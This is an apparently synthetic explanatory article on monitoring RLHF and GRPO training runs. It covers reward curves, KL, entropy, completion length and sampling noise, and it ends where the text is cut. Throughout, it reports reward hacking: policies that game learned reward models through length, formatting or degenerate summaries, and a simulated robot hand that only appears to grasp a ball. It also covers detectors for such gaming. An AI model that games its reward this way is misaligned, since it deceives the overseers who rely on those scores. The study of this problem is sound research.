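# Monitoring RLHF-style training with average reward curves and generated-versus-truth comparisons

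## What a policy-gradient run shows its operator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using scores. The model answers a prompt, a second network scores the answer, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The method became widely known with ChatGPT. Developers have since used the same training process for mathematics and programming, where a short program can score the answers.

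Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over all the sequences of tokens (words and word fragments) it could produce. A *completion* is a sequence sampled for a prompt. *Policy-gradient* methods sample completions, score them and make the high-scoring ones more likely. A large run produces thousands of completions at every step, far more than anyone can read, so its operator usually watches a curve of the average score and compares a handful of outputs with the correct answers. Whether the curve and the comparisons track accuracy depends on what goes into them, which in turn depends on the training step.

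### One training step

A step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy, written $\pi_\theta$ with $\theta$ for its weights, samples one or more completions $y$ for each prompt $x$, and a scorer returns a number $R(x,y)$, the reward. Training aims at the largest expected reward over the training prompts $D$:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

Computing $J$ exactly would take every possible completion of every prompt. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the estimate that stands in for it, the mean over the $B$ completions just sampled:

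$$\hat J(\theta)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}R(x_i,y_i)$$

This is the *average reward*, which the operator sees plotted against the step number. It estimates $J$ for the current policy and depends only on that policy, the training prompts, and the scorer the operator chose.

To raise $J$ the optimiser needs its gradient. In REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of the family, that gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(R(x,y)-b(x)\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

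The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that makes completion $y$ more probable, and the bracket in front of it sets the sign and size of the update. Here $b(x)$ is the *baseline*, an estimate of what the policy ordinarily scores on that prompt, so the update makes completions that score above the baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable. Subtracting $b$ reduces noise in the gradient estimate. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all completions sum to one, so $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero. Without a baseline, under a reward of 0 or 1, wrong answers would contribute nothing to the update, and the gradient for every correct answer would be multiplied by 1, however easy the prompt.

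Algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual choice in early RLHF, trains an extra network to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced for mathematics, samples a group of $G$ completions for the same prompt and compares each with its siblings:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

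The quantity $A_i$ is the *advantage* of completion $i$. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026), a practitioner's guide to these dashboards, gives the example of a group of four completions with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct completion gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The optimiser multiplies each completion's log-probability gradient by its advantage, takes a small step, and then samples again from the changed policy.

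Dividing by the standard deviation is contentious. If one of eight completions is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65, but if four are correct, each gets only +1.00. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduces a variant, Dr. GRPO, which Lambert describes as dropping the division to remove this bias towards lopsided groups. He adds that the bias may be useful, since the policy has something to learn from a hard prompt with only one correct completion. Two runs with the same average reward can therefore be making quite different updates.

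### Where the reward comes from

In RLHF proper, the scorer is a *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences between answers. Its scale is arbitrary, so an average score of 2.3 is meaningful only in comparison with another average from the same network. The score is also a *proxy reward*, which training maximises as a stand-in for what the operator wants. When the policy raises the score in ways that do not serve that goal, this is called *reward hacking*. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* mentions outputs stuffed with exclamation marks or emojis as an extreme case.

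A *verifiable reward* comes from a program, such as an answer check or a set of unit tests. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives +1 when the model's final answer is equivalent to the true one and −1 otherwise. The share of correct completions is therefore $(1+\hat J)/2$, where $\hat J$ is the average reward, so an average of −0.4 means 30% are correct and an average of zero means half are. This reward is still a proxy for correctness, though a closer one than a learned reward model. A parser can misread answers written as fractions, roots or formulas, so the *DAPO* team had a language model rewrite the competition problems to have integer answers.

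Many runs add several rewards together, typically one for correct format and one for a correct answer. If each is worth 1 point, an average of 1.2 could mean perfect format with 20% correct answers, or 60% on both. von Csefalvay recommends plotting the components separately, because the format reward tends to level off early, while correctness is still changing.

Even when a sound checker's result is the only component of the reward, the average reward curve shows the share of correct completions on *training* prompts, sampled with the randomness that training uses. This is closer to accuracy than a reward model's score is, but it doesn't measure performance on new problems.

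### Why the loss is a poor guide

A policy-gradient program prints a loss, but people used to watching the loss fall in supervised training can learn almost nothing about progress from it. *Part 3*, a chapter of OpenAI's teaching material on reinforcement learning, says that "the loss function means nothing" in this setting. A supervised loss measures error on a fixed body of data. The policy-gradient "loss" is useful only for its gradient, which equals the negative gradient of $J$ at the current weights and on data just sampled from them. Its value does not approximate $J$, even in expectation. After one update the data no longer come from the current policy, and pushing the loss lower on the same batch can wreck performance.

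GRPO makes the point almost comically. Write $\rho_i$ for the ratio between the probability of completion $i$ under the current weights and under the weights that sampled it. Leaving out refinements, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\rho_i A_i$$

On the first update after sampling, every $\rho_i$ equals 1. The advantages in a group sum to zero by construction, so $L$ is zero as well. Its gradient is $-\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$, which in general is not. (The cancellation is exact when each completion carries equal weight. Some libraries weight by token instead, and then the value drifts off zero according to whether the longer completions scored better than the shorter ones, which is again no measure of quality.)

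In May 2025, a user posted a full training log in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*. The run trained a model to propose settings for database queries, with four completions per prompt. All 48 logged lines show a loss of 0.0, while the size of the gradient stays between 0.066 and 0.125. Another forum member worked out that the tiny loss in the final summary, about 0.00002, was almost entirely a penalty for drift from the starting model, and told the user that the model was definitely training. The weights were changing, but the total reward did not rise. It averaged about 1.75 over the first 24 lines and 1.70 over the last 24, with individual lines ranging from 1.46 to 1.99. The format component, worth 1.0 of that total, was at its maximum from the first line.

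A loss of zero can also mean that learning has stopped. If all completions in a group receive the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. The group then contributes no policy gradient. Von Csefalvay's second example is the group 1, 1, 1, 1, where every completion has a perfect score. The group 0, 0, 0, 0 has the same effect on the weights, even though the policy still has much to learn.

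Groups in which every completion gets the same reward are common. For a prompt that the policy solves with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent completions has identical 0/1 rewards with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this probability is 6% at $p=0.3$ but 66% at $p=0.05$ or $p=0.95$. *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts with every completion correct kept rising through training, so fewer prompts in each batch supplied any gradient.

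Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source implementation, lists a metric for the fraction of samples whose group has zero reward spread. It is a safer gauge than the more prominent "reward_std". Von Csefalvay calls the spread of rewards within groups the single most important number in a GRPO run and points readers to reward_std for it, but the current manual defines reward_std over the full batch. If half the groups in a batch are entirely right and half are entirely wrong, the full-batch standard deviation is 0.5, the largest a 0/1 reward allows, but the policy gradient is zero.

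### What the other curves measure

With the loss out of the way, operators look at average reward together with three quantities that describe how the policy is changing.

*KL divergence* measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting model, the reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

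The divergence between the policy and the starting model is zero when the two agree, and grows as the policy favours completions that the starting model found unlikely. A value stuck near zero indicates that training is changing almost nothing, while a sudden jump points to an unstable update or an odd batch. The value does not show whether the change is an improvement, since a policy that learns algebra and one that learns to flatter the scorer both move away from the start. Hugging Face's older advice was to keep it between 0 and 10, and Lambert's *Lecture 4* gives a gradual rise to between 2 and 5 as an example of a healthy run. These ranges do not transfer well between programs, because some sum the divergence over a completion and others average it per token. The database run logged about 0.00055 per token, which comes to 0.13 over a completion of about 240 tokens.

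To penalize the policy for drifting from its starting model, RLHF usually reduces the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence between them. A reward curve may show the score before or after this reduction, and the two can move in opposite directions. Hugging Face warns that certain sampling settings can make the KL estimate negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus that the policy can exploit. Training runs for reasoning models often omit the penalty. *DAPO* omits it because a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Hugging Face's trainer now omits it by default, and logs no KL curve when it does.

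*Entropy* measures how spread out the policy's choices are. For one token it is $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$ over the candidates $k$, and programs report the average over all generated tokens. Four equally likely candidates give 1.39, while one candidate at 97% and three at 1% each give 0.17. Entropy can be expected to fall when a policy settles on good answers, but also when it settles on a single answer of any quality. In early runs of *DAPO*, entropy dropped quickly and the completions in some groups became nearly identical, which removes the differences that GRPO learns from.

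*DAPO* traces part of the entropy collapse to *clipping*, a rule inherited from PPO that stops rewarding a change once the ratio $\rho$ leaves a narrow band around 1. With the usual band of 0.2, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token at 0.9 has no effective ceiling. Widening the upper side to 0.28 kept entropy higher, and the accuracy of the paper's 32-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, went from 36% to 38%. But rising entropy doesn't guarantee that a run is healthy, since it also rose along with gibberish and repetition in overlong answers.

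*Completion length* is the easiest curve to plot and probably the most disputed. Wolfe, in *GRPO++*, interprets the steady lengthening common in reasoning runs as the model learning to use more computation on hard problems. Lambert's table of warning signs lists a monotonic increase as a likely exploit of the reward. Both can be right, for different tasks. A third cause is the loss formula. The original GRPO divides each completion's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short wrong one. Hugging Face has dropped that division based on *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Some lengthening may therefore come from the division rather than from reasoning or cheating.

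Length also affects reward through the cap that every run puts on generation. A program cut off halfway does not compile and scores zero, even if the policy was on the right track. *DAPO* reports that accuracy on the same AIME exam rose from 30% to 36% when truncated completions were excluded from learning. If average reward falls while more completions hit the cap, the drop may be due more to the cap than to the policy.

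### How much one point on the curve can move by chance

Suppose a step samples 256 completions, the reward is 0 or 1, and the average comes out at 0.30. If the 256 were independent draws, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{256}}\approx0.029$$

In practice they are rarely independent. A GRPO batch of that size might hold 32 freshly drawn prompts with eight completions each, and completions of one prompt tend to succeed or fail together because some prompts are easy and others hard. If the correlation between two completions of the same prompt is 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(8-1)\times0.5=4.5$, and the standard error becomes

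$$0.029\times\sqrt{4.5}\approx0.061$$

The batch carries about as much information as 57 independent completions. Even if the policy had not changed, the difference between two consecutive points would have a standard error of 0.086, so a move from 0.30 to 0.38 could easily be noise.

Eight ninths of that variance comes from which prompts were in the batch. Scoring the same 32 prompts every time would reduce the error of repeated sampling to about 0.020, but the results would apply only to those prompts. Adding completions per prompt hardly reduces the error. *DAPO* samples 16 completions for each of 512 prompts, or 8,192 completions. Under the same assumptions, one of its points would have a standard error of 0.015, three times the value calculated from the raw count of completions. With rewards of +1 and −1, all these errors double on the plotted scale.

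Dashboards usually reduce the jitter by smoothing. A trailing mean over 20 points cuts it from 0.061 to about 0.014, provided the batches are independent. But the mean combines rewards from 20 different policies, and those rewards are on average nine or ten steps old. A sudden collapse from 0.30 to 0.10 then looks like a gradual decline, which makes it harder for the operator to decide whether to stop. Smoothing also can't show the variation between whole runs, which Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, a textbook chapter, describes as noticeable from one *seed* (the number that fixes a run's randomness) to the next.

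Smoothing also doesn't correct for a changing mix of prompts. Suppose the policy solves 60% of easy prompts and 10% of hard ones. The average reward is 0.30 on a stretch of data with 40% easy prompts and 0.40 on a stretch with 60%, so the curve rises by a third even though the policy hasn't changed. Training files sorted by source or difficulty routinely produce such steps, in either direction.

Filtering can also hide improvement in the average reward curve. Groups of answers that are all right or all wrong supply no gradient, so *DAPO* discards them and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results. Suppose that early in a run the policy fails half the prompts completely, solves 10% completely, and averages 0.40 on the remaining 40%, for an overall average of 0.26. Later it fails 20% completely, solves 40% completely, and averages 0.40 on the rest, for an overall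 average of 0.56. A curve drawn after filtering shows 0.40 both times, even though accuracy has more than doubled, because prompts leave the plotted set as soon as the policy masters them. An operator therefore has to know whether the program computes its average before or after filtering.

### Measurements outside the reward curve

*Held-out accuracy* is the share of correct outputs on problems that training never used, judged by the task's own standard of correctness. For example, 150 right answers on 500 unseen algebra problems is an accuracy of 30%. Operators usually measure it on *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at intervals. Unlike the reward curve, it can use the same problems for every measurement, and it excludes any gain that comes from repeated practice on particular training prompts. A *control run* shows how much of a gain is due to the reward. It repeats the original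 run, changing only the reward to one that carries no information about correctness, such as a coin toss for each completion.

For outputs generated step by step, a score also depends on which earlier steps the model is given. Under *teacher forcing*, the evaluator supplies the true earlier steps and scores only the next one. In *free-running generation*, the model continues from its own earlier steps, including any mistakes. Suppose the true sequence is 2, 4, 8, 16, and a model doubles correctly except that it follows 4 with 6. With teacher forcing, it gets two of the three continuations right because the evaluator restores the 8 before the last step. Running freely from 2, it writes 4, 6, 12 and gets only one right. The gap can be much larger over long sequences. A model that is right on 99% of steps under teacher forcing, with independent errors, completes 200 steps without a mistake only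 13% of the time.

A *generated-versus-truth comparison* is any plot, table or rendering that puts a generated sequence next to the true or human-written one, called the *reference sequence*. An example is a forecast of next week's electricity demand plotted over the demand that meters later recorded. Hugging Face and Lambert both advise operators to read outputs as well as curves. A truncated answer or a broken prompt template is obvious in the output but nearly invisible in an average. However, a few samples give a far noisier estimate of accuracy than the curve does. An operator who checks eight completions will find four or more correct 19% of the time if true accuracy is 30%, and 41% of the time if it is 40%.

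## Summaries trained against a learned reward model

The same post can be summarised well in many different ways, so training a summariser by policy gradient requires a reward model learned from human choices. In an early OpenAI attempt, those choices were the problem. The paid labelers liked summaries that copied sentences from the original, and the researchers thought poorly of much that the labelers liked. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to fix this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* by giving labelers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Labelers ultimately agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

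### OpenAI's Reddit summaries

The data were 123,169 posts from the forum site Reddit, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens by the person who wrote the post. These human summaries were the reference sequences. Labelers saw a post with two candidate summaries and picked the better one, and the project collected 64,832 such comparisons. The reward model $r$ learned to predict the picks:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_0)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0))}}$$

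After training, the team shifted the scale so that the reference summaries averaged zero. A summary that scores one point above its reference has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred to it, and one that scores two points above has an 88% chance. The reward therefore predicts which summaries human judges will choose, and the team could test its predictions by asking them.

Training against the reward model worked when optimization was limited. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The training reward included the usual KL penalty, with coefficient $\beta$.

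To test how far a policy could be optimised against the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of it, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 produced policies with a KL of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0, and the most heavily optimised policy reached 250. Labelers then compared samples from these policies with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward was anti-correlated with human preference. The project's two final policies, trained against later reward models, ended at a KL of 18 and 14.

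At a KL of 250, the damage is obvious. One reference summary comes from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who "would like to learn how to do gymnastics". The over-optimised policy's version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and goes on to a profane demand for a change of policy, ending in "pls". The policy summarised posts about a landlord's broken fridge and a roommate's rent in nearly the same way. All three summaries contain "stubbornly" and "negatively effecting", and the gymnastics and fridge summaries share the same misspelling of "postpones". The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, but the repetition across posts reveals the problem, and a reader who saw only one pair would miss it.

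A generated-versus-truth comparison thus caught the extreme case, but an automatic version of it did much worse. ROUGE, a standard metric in summarisation, counts the words and phrases that an output shares with its reference. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, the level of chance, on pairs from the policy trained with human feedback. The reward models still agreed with labelers 62% of the time on the latter pairs. When the team optimised for ROUGE instead of the reward model, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level. This is to be expected when judges prefer the policy's summaries to the references, because being closer to the reference no longer makes a summary better.

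### A large reward model in place of the judges

The training data alone had taken thousands of labeller hours, and tracing the turning point for many reward models would have taken far more. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human labellers with a "gold standard" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score was defined as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90% of those labels and served as proxies. The policy was trained only on a proxy's score, while the experimenters recorded both the proxy and gold scores. The prompts were general written instructions, a category that includes summarising.

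The experiment compared PPO with *best-of-n* sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, draws $n$ completions and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n has an exact formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of 1,000 completions costs about 6 units of KL, and the best of 60,000 about 10. Gao and colleagues plotted both scores against $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. In every plot the gold score first rose and later fell, and two simple formulas fitted it:

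$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient above. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ before extending the experiment to 60,000, where the formula still held. Few fitted curves in this field have been tested as predictions in this way. The RL formula was not, and it cannot hold near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

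Both curves have a single peak. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the gold score is highest at $d^*=\alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) For RL, setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{dR_{\mathrm{RL}}}{dd}=\alpha-\beta\ln d-\beta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^*)=\beta d^*$$

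The gold score returns to its starting level when $\ln d=\alpha/\beta$. The distance $d$ is then $e$ times its value at the peak, and the KL is about 7.4 times its value there.

The paper plots its coefficients without printing their values, so the following example uses illustrative round numbers. The gold score has $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$, and the proxy score rises linearly at 0.2 per unit of $d$.

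| KL | $d$ | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| 225 | 15.0 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 4.02 | 0.00 |

The gold score peaks at a KL of about 55, while the proxy score keeps rising. The checkpoints at KL 25 and 100 have equal gold scores, although the second has twice the proxy reward. By a KL of 403, the gold score has lost all its gain but the proxy score is at its highest, so an operator choosing by average reward would pick this last checkpoint.

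The curves change little when plotted against training steps, because without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the step number, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the step number. If the gold score peaked at step 740, it would return to zero around step 2,000, while the proxy score rose steadily.

Lambert describes the same pattern in RLHF runs generally, with training reward continuing to climb while downstream evaluations peak and then decline. He adds that the reward model's scores also improve on a validation set. Testing on new prompts therefore doesn't reveal the decline if the same reward model does the scoring, because the policy has learned to produce what that model scores highly, and this generalises to new prompts.

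### Why the reward can follow a straight line

Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained an early assistant at Anthropic, found an approximately linear relation between reward and $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. This is consistent with a curve that bends and falls, because the linear relation is for the score being optimised and the falling curve is the gold score. Researchers normally cannot plot the gold score when they train against human preferences. Gao and colleagues also found that, after an early bend, their proxy scores eventually grew roughly linearly in $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, though the fit was so loose that they gave up on a formula for it.

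A short calculation shows why a line is natural. Suppose the scores of the starting model's completions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The way to gain the most average score for a given KL is to multiply each completion's probability by $e^{tr}$, where $r$ is its score and $t$ sets the strength, and then rescale. This raises the average score by $t\sigma^2$ and costs a KL of $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Eliminating $t$ gives

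$$\text{gain}=\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The calculation does not depend on what the score measures, so a reward model trained on nonsense would produce the same line if its scores had the same spread. A straight reward-KL plot is evidence that the optimiser is working, but it doesn't show whether the reward model is right.

The gold score's behaviour depends on how the proxy goes wrong. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on the proxy partly selects for noise, and a fixed fraction of each proxy gain is real:

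$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, two thirds of every gain in the proxy score is real, however far the optimisation goes. The gold line is then flatter than the proxy line but never turns down. The measured gold scores did turn down, so this kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to completions unlike any that the reward model saw in training. Perhaps longer answers were better throughout the training data, so the reward model scores length highly, and the policy learns to write answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

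In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, because the gold score depended only on the KL that the policy had reached. The penalty did raise the *proxy* score at a given KL, so a penalised run would look better on a reward-KL plot without getting a better gold score. The team warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings.

KL thresholds don't carry over between methods. RL used far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted gold score against proxy score.

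### How much of the reward is length

To limit the effect of length, the Reddit project kept only posts whose reference summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, but its policies still learned to write longer summaries than the references. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback policy and its supervised counterpart. Correcting for length lowered labelers' preference for the feedback policy over the references by about five points, to roughly 65%.

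The reward model was more biased toward long summaries than the people it was trained to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. Across all edits, the larger reward model favored the improved version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate for a separate group of humans. When the edit made the summary shorter, the rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for humans.

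For pairs of news article summaries sampled from one supervised model, picking the longer summary agreed with labelers 62.4% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the large reward model and 66.9% for another labeler. Chance agreement is 50%, so length alone gives about three quarters of the reward model's improvement over chance. Some of that is legitimate, since a longer summary can cover more of the article. But a policy optimised against such a reward model can increase its score substantially just by writing more.

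*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found across three settings that longer responses accounted for most of the improvement in reward. It also found that a reward based purely on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised models in downstream evaluations. The second result implies that the evaluations also favoured length, so agreement between reward and evaluation is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems.

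An operator can use data already at hand to roughly estimate how much of a rise in reward comes from longer completions. Suppose that among the starting model's own completions, each extra token goes with 0.04 more reward, and that during training the mean length rises from 30 to 45 tokens while the average reward rises by 1.0. The 15 extra tokens would account for a rise of 0.6, leaving 0.4 for everything else. This estimate assumes that the relation between length and reward stays the same as the policy changes.

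*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. The paper studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same $d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$ formula, with half the error of a quadratic fit.

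### What a better reward model changes

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models moved the peak to a higher KL. For RL, $\alpha$ could be held constant across sizes while $\beta$ shrank smoothly, and because $\beta$ sits in an exponent, small changes in it have large effects. In the illustration above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.08 moves the peak from a KL of 55 to about 245 and raises its height from 0.74 to 1.25. A KL range that was safe with another project's reward model is therefore of very little use as a guide.

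Policy size made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

More preference data helped as well, once there were enough. Below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were little better than chance, and going over the same comparisons four times did not help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the rule for data that the earlier work lacked. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

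$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

The $K$ in this formula is the straight-line limit derived above, which they prove for normally distributed true rewards. The $\ln M$ comes from a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, so they can at most identify the best of those, and the expected maximum of $2M$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{2\ln(2M)}$.

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises $\ln M$ from 9.2 to 11.5, which allows about 2.3 more units of KL and should increase the gain by about 12%, a small improvement for ten times the labelling. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Those tests used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the policy. PPO uses KL far less efficiently, so its budget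 would be different in absolute units.

New comparisons are more useful than additional old ones if they come from the current policy. The Reddit project trained its final reward models partly on comparisons between summaries from policies already optimised against the previous reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run into $k$ rounds, each with a retrained reward model, adds $\beta d\ln k$ to the gold score. With the illustrative numbers, four rounds would add about 1.0 at the old peak, more than doubling the score there. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good around the new policy as the first was around the old one, which nobody had tested when they wrote.

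The reward curve depends on the spread of the reward model's scores as well as their accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) shows that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if its scores barely differ among the completions the policy produces. Suppose a policy writes two summaries equally often. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 rank them just as well as scores of 0 and 1, but the REINFORCE gradient is a hundred times smaller. (GRPO cancels this difference in scale by dividing by the standard deviation.) A less accurate reward model with a wider spread can therefore produce a better policy in the same number of steps. Since an accurate reward model can produce a flat reward curve, and an inaccurate one a steep curve, the slope is not a reliable measure of accuracy.

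Scoring a whole response with one number is another source of instability. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that a single score for a long response makes it unclear how much credit each part deserves, which contributes to length bias and occasional collapses of the reward. Their method replaces each sentence in turn with variants, records how the score changes, and divides the total among the sentences and then among the words. The shares add up to the original score by construction, so the method can steady training but inherits any error in that score. An answer with three excellent sentences and one false one can have the same average as an answer with four mediocre sentences, and the reward curve will not distinguish them.

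### Finding the turn without a gold model

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to compression. A reward model reduces truthfulness, tone, coverage and many other qualities to one number, so very different outputs can receive the same score, and training drifts towards whichever is easiest to produce.

This suggests a test that needs no gold score, in which we change an output in a way that should not matter and see whether the reward changes. Akter, Shihab and Sharma built a detector on this principle in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. An Evaluator Stress Test makes controlled changes to an output, checks that the meaning is intact, and separates the part of the score that depends on format from the part that depends on content. If a checkpoint's summaries score 0.8 points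 higher than the previous checkpoint's, and rewriting them in plain prose with the same facts removes 0.7 of that gain, the policy has learned mostly formatting.

The published evidence for the stress test is thin. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from 15 reinforcement-learning environments, it achieved 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall, meaning that about four in five of its alarms were right and it caught about four in five of the real cases. But *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports the same precision and recall, on the same number of labelled episodes, for a set of six detectors built from anomaly statistics and correlations, so it is hard to tell how much the stress test itself contributed. Two of those detectors also compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which an RLHF operator does not have. The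 environments were arcade games, simulated robots and grid worlds rather than text.

The Reddit project had tried something similar by hand. When labelers swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, the large reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. This is reassuring for the kind of summaries tested. But edited human summaries don't include text like the gymnastics example, so a stress test has to use the current policy's own outputs and be repeated as the policy changes. Even then, it finds only the weaknesses that its designer thought to test. Fresh human comparisons don't have this limit, and they serve the same purpose in this task as hidden tests do for code.

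### Whether the gold score can stand for people

The gold experiments all treat one reward model as the truth, although that model was itself trained on human comparisons and must have errors of its own. Gao and colleagues write that their set-up captures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. They also note that reward models may share errors. Their gold and proxy models all used the GPT-3 architecture. Wherever both went wrong in the same way, the gold score would have kept rising while a human reader saw no improvement, so the experiments would understate the problem.

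The rise and fall does not depend on the gold model, because it had already appeared in human labelers' judgements of the Reddit summaries, and it appeared again when GPT-4 judged policies trained without any reward model. Aouad and colleagues also paired gold and proxy models from different families, a Llama model and Qwen models, which should reduce shared errors, though both families were trained on much of the same internet text. The synthetic experiments cannot show the KL at which a given run will start producing summaries that people like less. That point depends on the reward model and the people judging, so finding it requires new judgements.

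Human judgements can also be wrong. Labelers agree with researchers on only 77% of pairs, and they can favour output that merely looks right. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned to appear to grasp a ball.

One of the paper's examples shows how the gold score can fail on a single question. The researchers asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and picked the answer with the highest proxy score from increasingly large samples. The best of ten was "A sponge", the riddle's usual answer, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an explanation of potholes, which had the highest proxy score of all and a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. A reader who saw only this question would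 conclude that heavy optimisation had helped, but the average over many questions showed the opposite.

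## Translation and mathematics models that improved under uninformative rewards

The reward models in the summarisation runs were informative about quality, at least until the policy had moved too far from its starting point. Control runs use rewards that carry no information, yet the test score rose in several of them.

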